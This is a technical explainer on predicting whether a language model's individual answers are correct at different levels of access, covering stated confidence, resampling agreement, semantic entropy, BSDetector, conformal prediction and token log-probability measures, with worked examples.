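# Predicting whether an AI model's answer is correct with text-only, log-probability and full access

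## What is being predicted, and what each level of access reveals

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. It writes false answers as fluently as true ones. A correctness predictor takes a question and the model's answer and outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be right. If the scores are good enough, a clinic or a software firm could have a person check the low-scoring answers and use the rest unchecked.

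The information available to a predictor depends on its level of access to the model. Many of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, and customers reach them through an API, a programming interface that returns text and sometimes a few probabilities. Other developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and anyone who downloads them can read every intermediate calculation. Researchers disagree about how much these calculations help predict errors.

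### One answer rather than an average

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, define the target as P(is_correct(r̂) | q, r, r̂), the probability that the answer r̂ is correct given the question q and the full response r that contains it. Correctness here is a yes-or-no label. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, set the label to 1 when the answer matches a reference answer and to 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues let the models answer freely and used a second model, which could see the reference answer, to grade them. Any grading errors affect every figure reported for the predictor.

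A correctness predictor estimates whether each individual answer is right, while benchmark accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. For example, Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, answers 78.8% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Giving each of its answers a score of 0.788 would be right on average but would not show which answers were wrong. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, call predicting overall accuracy task-level prediction and predicting whether each answer is correct instance-level prediction.

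A predictor can also run before the model answers, from the question alone. It then estimates how often the model gets this kind of question right, so it gives the same estimate for correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

Much of the relevant literature is labelled uncertainty quantification. An inverted uncertainty score can usually serve as a correctness score, but a model can be uncertain and still be right. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that some questions have several equally valid responses. For example, a model asked to name a French river may be uncertain whether to answer the Seine or the Loire, but both are correct. A model can also be confident and wrong if it has learned something false.

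### One question on its way through a model

Take an invented example, with made-up numbers and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia.

The model splits the question into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. At the last token of the question, the top layer's list might begin (0.8, −1.3, 0.1, …) and have several thousand entries, none labeled with what it represents.

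A final matrix multiplication turns that list into one raw score per token in the vocabulary, the logit z. Say the logits are 3.0 for "Canberra", 2.0 for "Sydney", 0.0 for "Melbourne" and −1.0 for "Perth". The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities, which in logarithms is a subtraction:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The four exponentials add up to 28.84, whose logarithm is 3.36. The log-probabilities are therefore −0.36, −1.36, −3.36 and −4.36, and the probabilities about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. (Adding 5 to every logit would leave all of these unchanged, so log-probabilities give back the logits only up to an unknown constant.)

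Next the program picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random one drawn with these probabilities. Suppose it picks "Canberra". It appends the token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, describe the path as two functions: one takes the question and the weights to a series of token distributions, and the other, decoding, takes the distributions to text. For an answer of several tokens, the log-probability of the whole is the sum over its tokens:

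log P(y | x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | y_1 … y_{j−1}, x)

Here x is the question and y is the answer. The result is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. A model may assign a high total probability to answers that name Canberra but split it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

Finally, the user asks how sure the model is, and it writes "95%", which is its stated confidence. The model generated this figure like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the 0.70.

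The three levels of access look in at different points on this path.

| Access | Where it looks in | What the evaluator sees in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | After a token has come out | "Canberra", and "95%" on request |
| Log-probability | After the softmax | The text, plus −0.36 for "Canberra" and perhaps −1.36 for "Sydney" |
| Full | Anywhere | All of the above, plus the logits, the activations and the weights |

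An evaluator with text-only access can estimate token probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, about seven of ten replies will be "Canberra". The standard error of an estimate from ten replies is roughly 0.14, and reducing it to 0.014 takes a thousand replies. Counting replies does not reveal the model's activations.

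### What authors mean by "black-box"

Many papers call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use the terms inconsistently. Kang and colleagues use all three and class token probabilities as grey-box. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also class log-probabilities as grey-box. So do Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, although their grey-box category can include some activations as well. Ou and colleagues have only two levels and class token probabilities as white-box. *UQLM* (2025) describes a Python package whose WhiteBoxUQ class contains methods that use token probabilities. Sam and colleagues describe their method as "completely black-box", although its features are the probabilities of the token "yes" in reply to follow-up questions.

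Surveys sometimes give the same method contradictory labels. P(True) measures the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a given answer to a question is correct. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, and Ou and colleagues as white-box. The two surveys disagree in the same way about Semantic Density, which samples several answers and measures how closely the likelier ones cluster in meaning around the answer under test. *Semantic Density* (2024) lists the method's need for output probabilities as a limitation, so text alone is not enough to run it.

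A workable rule is to classify a method by the least access it needs to run as described. P(True) and Semantic Density then need log-probability access, while a variant of P(True) that asks the model fifty times and counts the yes answers is text-only. Under this rule, access depends on the evaluator's position, whereas some authors treat it as a property of the model. For example, Ou and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3 through DeepSeek's API, class it as closed-source, although DeepSeek publishes the weights.

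### Grading the predictor

Ten invented answers, sorted by the score that some predictor gave them, are enough to show the three usual measures.

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 right-wrong pairs. The predictor orders all but one correctly, scoring the wrong answer at 0.95 above the right answer at 0.94, so its AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

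Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. The ten scores rank the answers very well but are far too high, averaging 0.945 when only half the answers are right. The standard measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is calculated by grouping answers into bins by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE is 0.445.

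Rescaling the scores fixes this without changing their order. If the top five scores become 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and the bottom five become 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, the AUROC stays at 0.96. The top five now average 0.80 with four of five right, and the bottom five average 0.20 with one of five right, so the ECE is zero with one bin for each group. However, choosing these numbers required knowing which answers were right, and a fit to ten answers gives almost no evidence about calibration on new ones. Scores can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly. A score of 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated on these ten, because five are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

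The same split appears in real data. Xiao and colleagues scored answers by Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Spider, a benchmark that asks for database queries. P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.891 with an ECE of 0.352. Fine-tuning a predictor on a record of which earlier answers the model got right raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.901, but greatly improved calibration, lowering the ECE to 0.028.

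Coverage is the share of questions on which the evaluator accepts the model's answer instead of sending it elsewhere. Accepting the top four answers in the table gives 40% coverage with no errors. At 60% coverage, five of the six accepted answers are right, and at 100%, half are. One can also set a maximum error rate and find the highest coverage that stays within it. In the table, that is 40% if at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, and 60% if the limit is 20%. These results depend only on how the answers are ranked, provided there are labelled answers for setting the threshold. Some researchers, including Ou and colleagues, use "coverage" mainly for formal guarantees, for instance that a set of candidate answers contains the right one at a chosen rate.

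Accuracy, the share of a predictor's right-or-wrong calls that are correct, is an unreliable measure of how well the predictor tells right answers from wrong ones. A predictor that called every one of Gemma3-27B's MMLU answers right would score 78.8%, because the model gets that share of them right.

### Why more access cannot hurt in principle

The model computes its logits from its activations, and the text is a draw from the resulting probabilities. An evaluator with full access can see all three, and one with log-probability access also has the text. So the best possible predictor at a higher level can always do at least as well as the best one below, because it can ignore whatever the extra access brings. Writing R* for the lowest expected error that any predictor could achieve at a level:

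R*(full) ≤ R*(log-probability) ≤ R*(text-only)

This is closely related to the data processing inequality in information theory, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) discuss in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), so no computation on the data X can increase the information it carries about Y.

The argument holds only if the higher level of access still includes the answer's text. A predictor that uses only the activations at the end of the question, before the answer is sampled, can't take into account whether the model answered "Canberra" or "Sydney", so a predictor that uses only the answer's text may be more accurate.

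If "best possible" means having unlimited knowledge and computing power, both inequalities become equalities, because the question and answer together already determine whether the answer is right. A predictor that knew every capital city, for example, could mark this answer correctly from the text alone. Extra access helps real predictors only because their knowledge and computing power are limited.

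Xu and colleagues built their theory for such cases. They measure how much X improves the prediction of Y by the best model in a permitted family V. For example, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text in the classical sense, but almost none for a reader who can't decrypt it. Activations may be like the encrypted message for a simple predictor, or they may contain the model's partial check of its answer in a form that a linear formula can use. Experiments have to determine which is the case. The nesting argument still holds for limited families, as long as the family includes predictors that give the extra inputs a weight of zero.

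### Why a trained predictor can do worse with more

Nobody has the best predictor in a family. People have the one they fitted to some number of labelled answers, and here extra inputs can do harm. Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the usable information that one estimates from N examples and its true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ it is no more than

4·R_N + 2B·√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

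where B caps the size of the log-probabilities that the predictor may output, and R_N measures how flexible the family is, roughly how well it can fit pure noise. Stated confidence gives a predictor one number to weigh. An activation vector gives it several thousand, and with only a few hundred labelled answers some combination of those thousands will separate right from wrong by accident. Boiling the data down first can therefore help. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts the point, a feature computed from the data creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

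The problem gets worse when the questions come from a new dataset. Sam and colleagues fitted linear predictors to answers by Llama 3 70B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The predictor that used the model's hidden state, its activations at the last token, fell to an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. One that used the logits over the whole vocabulary reached 0.57. Their own predictor, which used the answers to roughly 50 follow-up questions, reached 0.90. When they fitted the predictors on Natural Questions and tested them on SQuAD, the figures were 0.50, 0.53 and 0.79 respectively.

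This result doesn't contradict the inequality, because an evaluator with the weights could ask the same follow-up questions. Each question requires running the model again, which adds information that a single hidden state may lack. A fair test of access would give the full-access predictor those replies too, along with the same labelled answers.

Ostmeier and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training, because both of the predictors they compare have full access. One is a probe, a small classifier fitted to hidden states. The other needs no fitting and averages how widely the model's attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens, spread their weight. A trained probe helps on the kind of question used for fitting. On new kinds of question, the hidden-state probe scored 0.739, close to the 0.736 that the plain average scored over all their models and datasets.

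## Signals available from text alone

An evaluator with text-only access can ask the model how sure it is, ask it the same question again, or read any reasoning it prints before its answer. The methods below combine these three sources and require between zero and about 25 extra calls per question.

### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least compute adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. That number is the score, so the method needs no extra call or further computation.

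In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked models how confident they were in their answers to up to 250 questions from each of 12 question-answering datasets. GPT-4's stated confidences had an average AUROC of 0.650 and Claude-v1.3's 0.644, while GPT-3.5's, at 0.515, were barely better than chance. The results hardly changed across 24 prompts, some of which asked for phrases such as "very sure" or let the model explain its confidence.

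One cause is that GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, on half the questions, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. AUROC counts a tied pair as half right. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to get a 0.9, a quarter of all right-wrong pairs would be ties, and a perfect ordering of the other pairs would give an AUROC of 0.875. GPT-4's AUROC was far lower, so its confidences must also have ranked many of the untied pairs in the wrong order.

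A model may contain better information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence conveys. Llama 2 70B's stated confidences had an average AUROC of 0.548, while the probabilities it assigned to its answers reached 0.738. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss in small open models. When asked for a numerical confidence, these models gave the highest possible value on roughly 87% to 97% of questions, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. However, the average confidence of several models on a question tracked its difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50.

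Stated confidence does much better in some tests. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, averaged five stated confidences per question and got AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 for GPT-4 on four datasets with short free-text answers. Their study differed from that of Shrivastava and colleagues in its questions, its grading by word overlap with a reference answer, and its averaging over several replies, so it's hard to know which difference explains the higher AUROCs.

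### Stated confidence in newer models

Reasoning models write out a long trace of their working before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the trace, which can depend only on the question, from confidence stated after it, which can also depend on the working. Confidence stated after the trace might predict correctness much better than GPT-4's stated confidence did in 2023.

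*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. With one reply per question, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other science and technical subjects, and 0.685 in the humanities. Results for individual subjects ranged from 0.574 in law to 0.792 in engineering. The averages suggest a modest improvement over GPT-4's 0.650, but the questions and models are different, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of progress.

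Results for recent closed models are just as uneven. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied agents, models that act by writing code or issuing tool calls (structured requests to other software). One unnamed closed model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598 on hard programming problems and 0.788 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Another model from the same family reached 0.914 on AppWorld. An evaluator can't assume that stated confidence that works on one kind of task will work on another.

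Training a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy may not improve the ranking of its answers by confidence. The model could learn to state its average accuracy every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* both note that this would look well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Resampling agreement

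The second source is repetition. The evaluator sends the same question K times with random sampling switched on, finds the most common answer, and uses the share of replies that gave it as the score:

agreement = (replies giving the most common answer) / K

If seven of ten replies name Canberra, the score is 0.7. The method requires K calls, which take little compute for short answers but a lot for reasoning models. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per reply.

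They compared agreement, stated confidence, and a plain average of the two. When there was more than one reply, they averaged the stated confidences of the replies that gave the most common answer. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Signal | Replies | Mathematics | Other science and technical | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
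| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence and agreement together predicted correctness better with two replies than either signal alone did with eight. Agreement between two replies can only be 1 or 0.5, so it's even coarser than stated confidence, but it separates many answers that have the same stated confidence. Any weighting that included both signals did about equally well.

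The size of the gain in mathematics calls for some caution because a third of that average comes from AIME, a competition with only 60 questions in the test. On AIME, the combined score with two replies beat a single stated confidence by 0.23, compared with 0.07 on the 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some subjects also show the opposite of the average result. In law, for example, agreement among eight replies scored 0.668 and stated confidence scored 0.594.

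Reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens for each. Agreement was a markedly weaker signal of correctness with high effort, while stated confidence held up. A plausible explanation is that a model with a long trace tries and discards several answers before it replies, so disagreement that would have appeared between short replies occurs within a single trace instead.

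### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for multiple choice and numbers but not for free text, where "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. It groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

Suppose an evaluator asks for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these invented replies.

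| Reply | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | A |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | A |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | A |
| "Sydney" | 2 | B |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | B |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | C |

A natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another, does the grouping. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other. The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with natural logarithms the entropy is

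H = −Σ p log p = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90

Counting the six wordings as six different answers would have given an entropy of 1.70, with nearly half of it coming from differences in phrasing. H would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same thing, and log 10, or 2.30, if no two did. The evaluator uses −H as the correctness score because low entropy should go with right answers.

The version here is text-only because it estimates each group's share by counting. The original method used token probabilities, as Chen and Mueller (2023) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model*. Both versions compute entropy for the question as a whole, so H would still be 0.90 if the customer had received "Sydney". Agreement can be computed for each answer, and is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney.

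How well semantic entropy works depends on the model. In the comparison by Pedapati and colleagues, it had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 for GPT-4 on four question-answering datasets, but only 0.61 to 0.75 for Llama-2-13B. For Llama, the average word overlap between replies did better on all four datasets. Their prompts mostly asked for answers of under five words, which leaves less variation in phrasing to remove by grouping replies with the same meaning.

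Sampled programs need to be compared by what they do, because two programs can do the same thing with very different code. Zhao and colleagues found that agreement between the text of sampled programs predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64. On two of the benchmarks, they also grouped programs by their behavior on the problem's public tests, and agreement then had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. But this method requires running the code on tests, which many real tasks don't have, and the test results are themselves direct evidence of correctness.

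### Errors that repeat

Agreement and semantic entropy both rely on a model giving different answers to a repeated question when it hasn't learned the answer. But a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats when it is sampled again. They took each model's first answer at temperature 0 (temperature controls how random sampling is), then drew 15 more replies at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 replies meant the same as the first. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, using one set of wrong answers made up entirely of self-consistent errors and another containing none.

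Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the ordinary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The second range follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, which is the best possible score. No right answer can beat it, only tie with it, so the AUROC can't be above 0.5 if the same replies are used to select the errors and to score them. (The two figures slightly above 0.5 suggest that the scoring used separate replies or a slightly different calculation.)

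This problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Ordinary errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So asking again misses a larger share of a better model's errors. Drawing 100 replies instead of 15 would catch a few errors where the model very rarely changes its answer, but it would take much more compute and still miss the rest.

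### Models that hardly vary

Agreement can also fail to predict correctness because the model gives nearly the same output every time, whether it's right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues sampled each tool call five times at temperature 0.8 and used agreement to predict whether the call the model made at temperature 0 was correct. For two closed models, 94% to 96% of the resampled calls were identical, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. For two open models whose calls varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81. Across all five models tested, the more often a model's samples were unanimous, the worse agreement predicted correctness, with a correlation of −0.96. Five models is a small sample, but the relationship is expected, because unanimous calls all get the same agreement score, which can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones.

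Take an invented case with 1,000 calls, of which 300 are wrong. Suppose the five samples disagree on only 50 calls, and suppose, as generously as possible, that all 50 are wrong. Agreement then ranks those 50 below every correct call. The other 250 wrong calls tie with all 700 correct ones, and each tie counts as half:

AUROC = (50 × 1 + 250 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.58

When a model almost always repeats the same answer, disagreement between its answers predicts errors at close to chance level, even if every disagreement points to a real error. A second model's probabilities still ranked the unanimous cases with an AUROC of 0.72.

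An evaluator can try to make the answers vary more by raising the temperature, where the provider allows it, or by changing the prompt. Rewording the question might also expose some self-consistent errors, if the model's answer depends on the wording.

### BSDetector

Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, combines a changed prompt with questions about the answer. It uses eight model calls per answer. The first gets the answer itself, at temperature 0. The next five repeat the question at temperature 1, with an added instruction to explain step by step. The last two show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain, the second time with the words "Are you really sure". They offered these three options because asking for a number from 0 to 100 tended to give values above 90 every time.

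For each of the five extra replies, an NLI model estimates the probability that the reply contradicts y. It does this in both orders, and s_i is one minus the average. A second term, r_i, is 1 if the reply matches y exactly and 0 otherwise. The scores combine as

O = (1/5) Σ (0.8 s_i + 0.2 r_i)

C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S

where S is the average of the two self-assessments, with "correct" worth 1, "not sure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0.

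Suppose the model answers "Canberra". Four of the five replies match it, each with s = 0.98, and one names Sydney, with s = 0.05, so O is 0.794. If the model picks "correct" the first time and "not sure" the second, S is 0.75 and the final score C is 0.78.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, BSDetector had an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.660 for plain resampling and 0.831 for the self-assessments alone. On TriviaQA, BSDetector had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.689 for resampling and 0.655 for the self-assessments.

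Much of the gain in mathematics came from the step-by-step instruction. Without it, the GSM8K score fell from 0.951 to 0.837. GPT-3.5 wrote its original answers without that instruction, and only 47% of them were right. The five extra replies included written working, so comparing them with the original answer partly checked it against a more careful version of the same model. BSDetector would probably gain less with a reasoning model, which already works through the problem before its first answer.

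The method's performance also depends on how it compares answers. On a multiple-choice set of commonsense questions it scored 0.769, and replacing the NLI comparison with simple word overlap raised the score to 0.857. Chen and Mueller warn that NLI models can be unreliable on single-word statements. The weights also limit how far the follow-up questions can lower the score of a self-consistent error. If all five replies repeat the wrong answer and the model then rejects it twice, the method still gives the answer a score of about 0.7.

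### Classifiers trained on the replies

BSDetector's weights are fixed in advance. Pedapati and colleagues instead learned them from answers already marked right or wrong. They collected five replies to the original prompt and five to each of four altered versions, about 25 calls per question. The alterations were:

- translating the text into French and back
- moving sentences that contain names to new positions
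- repeating one of those sentences
- removing common words such as "the" and "are"

Paraphrasing or reordering a passage in the prompt should not change the model's answer. In one example, the passage states that Normandy is a region of France, and the prompt asks which country Normandy is in. The model answers Iceland when the passage is paraphrased and Denmark when it is reordered.

Each group of replies yields two features, the number of distinct meanings and the average word overlap between replies. (A further feature checks whether two halves of one reply contradict each other, but it needs replies of several sentences.) A logistic regression turns the features f_k into a probability:

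P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_k w_k f_k)))

It learns the weights w_k and the constant b from 1,000 labelled questions.

The resulting AUROCs on the four question-answering datasets were 0.91 to 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.83 to 0.92 for Llama-2-13B. The best competing method for Llama-2-13B reached 0.74 to 0.79, and giving the competing methods the same number of calls made almost no difference. But those methods used no labelled answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of labels from that of altered prompts. With 250 labels instead of 1,000, GPT-4's AUROCs were 0.89 to 0.93. Cutting the replies per prompt from five to three lowered AUROC by at most 0.03.

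A classifier trained on Mistral-7B's replies also worked on GPT-4's, scoring 0.91 to 0.95. An evaluator could therefore label the answers of a cheap open model and use the resulting classifier on a closed one, at least for the same kind of question. The researchers didn't test transfer between datasets, which they expected to be harder because only some datasets include a passage to read. The most useful features also varied by dataset, with sentence order mattering most on SQuAD, where every question comes with a passage, and plain resampling on TriviaQA, where none does.

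These results rely on a loose standard of correctness, in which an answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference is above 0.3. On summaries written by BART, a small language model, the AUROC was only 0.57.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

None of the scores so far has a guarantee about error rates. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of answers instead of a single answer. The usual versions for language models need logits, but *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses how often each answer appears among repeated samples. When answers are equally frequent, it separates them with finer measures such as similarity of meaning.

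A simplified version with frequency alone shows how it works. The evaluator needs n calibration questions with known answers. For each one, they sample the model several times and record one minus the share of samples that gave the right answer, so a high value means the model rarely found it. To miss the right answer at most a fraction α of the time, they sort these values and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose own value is no higher than q. Then

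P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th value. If that value is 0.8, the set contains every answer that appears in at least 20% of the samples. For the ten invented replies about Australia, the set includes Canberra and Sydney but not Melbourne. The method requires one round of sampling per question, plus the calibration questions.

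The guarantee holds for any model, however bad its answers, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. It's an average over questions, so the sets could contain the right answer 98% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. It also applies to sets, so it doesn't mean that an answer alone in its set has a 90% chance of being right. A self-consistent error produces a set containing only a wrong answer, and that set counts toward the 10% of sets allowed to miss the right answer.

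Sampling adds another difficulty, because the right answer may never appear among the samples. If that happens on ten or more of the 99 calibration questions, the threshold rises to 1. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because the set has to include every possible answer, even those the model never gave.

### Reading the reasoning

A reasoning trace contains much more text than an answer and a number. It may show the model trying an approach, reaching a contradiction and starting again, so a reader might expect to find signs of error in it.

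Del and colleagues had a model read the full trace in a second pass and give a confidence score. On a subset of their tasks outside mathematics, they compared three instructions for this judge: simply rate the answer, check whether the reasoning steps are valid, or look for hedging and other expressions of certainty.

| Method | Mathematics | Other science and technical | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
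| Stated confidence, plain request | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Judge rates the answer | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge checks the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge looks for hedging | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

Reading the trace improved prediction by less than 0.02 at best and often made it worse. This is less surprising given that a model that states its confidence after reasoning already has access to the trace. Looking for hedging was the worst method in every column. Combining a second sample with stated confidence improved prediction much more than a judge did, and also needs only one extra pass.

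Trace length is another possible signal. In one model examined in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, longer traces tended to come with lower stated confidence (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty). Long reasoning may itself lower stated confidence, or hard questions may cause both. Because the correlation is with confidence rather than correctness, it doesn't establish that length predicts errors.

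All of this evidence comes from open models, whose full traces anyone can read. Customers of many closed models see only a summary. A summary can't contain more information about correctness than its trace, and it may leave out the abandoned attempts that would be most useful to a judge. It could still be easier to judge than thousands of tokens of raw reasoning, but Del and colleagues didn't test summaries, and their results with full traces give little reason to expect a large gain.

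## Token log-probabilities: what they add and what it costs to do without them

Resampling and stated confidence are indirect ways to estimate probabilities that the model computes anyway. With log-probability access, an evaluator can read these probabilities from a single reply, but must still turn at least one number per token into one score for the answer. There are several ways to do this.

### Five measures on one answer

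Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "It's Canberra." The reply has three tokens, with these invented probabilities.

| Position | Token chosen | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It's" 0.40 | "Canberra" 0.35, "The" 0.25 |
| 2 | "Canberra" 0.70 | "Sydney" 0.26, "Melbourne" 0.03, "Perth" 0.01 |
| 3 | "." 0.98 | "!" 0.02 |

The sequence probability is the product 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.27. It falls with every added token, so a longer answer gets a lower score even if the extra words are harmless. Ten more tokens, each with probability 0.8, would cut it to about a tenth of its value.

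The length-normalized form averages the log-probabilities over the L tokens before converting back:

exp((1/L) Σ log p_j) = exp(−1.293 / 3) = 0.65

(Its reciprocal, 1.54, is the perplexity.) Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it can hide a low probability on the token that determines whether the answer is correct. If a reply has ten tokens with probability 0.99 and an eleventh, the name, with probability 0.10, the length-normalized score is still 0.80.

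Token entropy, −Σ p log p over all candidates at a position, also accounts for tokens the model didn't choose. It is 1.08 at the first position, 0.75 at the second and 0.10 at the third, with a mean of 0.64. A simpler measure is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, which is 0.05, 0.44 and 0.96 at these positions.

The model is least certain at the first token by both measures. The candidates there are different phrasings, and only the second token decides which city the answer names. Finding the token that determines the answer is easy in a multiple-choice test and much harder in free text.

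Sequence probability is also lower when the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) discusses this as surface form competition. In the example, suppose that "The" always leads to "The capital is" and then to the same four cities with the same probabilities. The total probability of answers naming Canberra is 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.81, three times that of the reply the evaluator received.

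The last measure, P(True), avoids this because the model judges its answer with a single token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.63, "no" has 0.07 and other tokens share the rest, the usual score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07), or 0.90. Wording still matters slightly, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a version that asks for "True" or "False" and adds up the probabilities of spellings such as "True" and "TRUE".

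On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, that version was better calibrated than the answer's average log-likelihood. For Phi-2, a small open model, its expected calibration error was 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.13 for the average log-likelihood. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its error was 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.38. Both scores would need rescaling to be usable as probabilities for the second model.

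### What each grade of exposure allows

The narrowest of the three grades of log-probability access returns the log-probability of each token the model generated, which is enough to compute the sequence probability and its length-normalized form. The next grade also returns the k most likely tokens at each position. The `lm_polygraph.utils.api_with_uncertainty` module in LM-Polygraph, a Python toolkit for uncertainty scores, is written for APIs that return this format, with each token accompanied by its log-probability and a list of top alternatives with theirs.

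A top-k list gives the exact margin if k is at least 2, but it only approximates the entropy. With k = 2 at the second position, the evaluator knows the top two probabilities, 0.70 and 0.26, and can infer that the remaining probability is 0.04. Treating the remainder as a single token gives an entropy of 0.73, slightly below the true 0.75. The error is larger when the remainder is large and spread over many tokens. P(True) usually needs a top-k list too, because the evaluator needs the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" to normalize the score.

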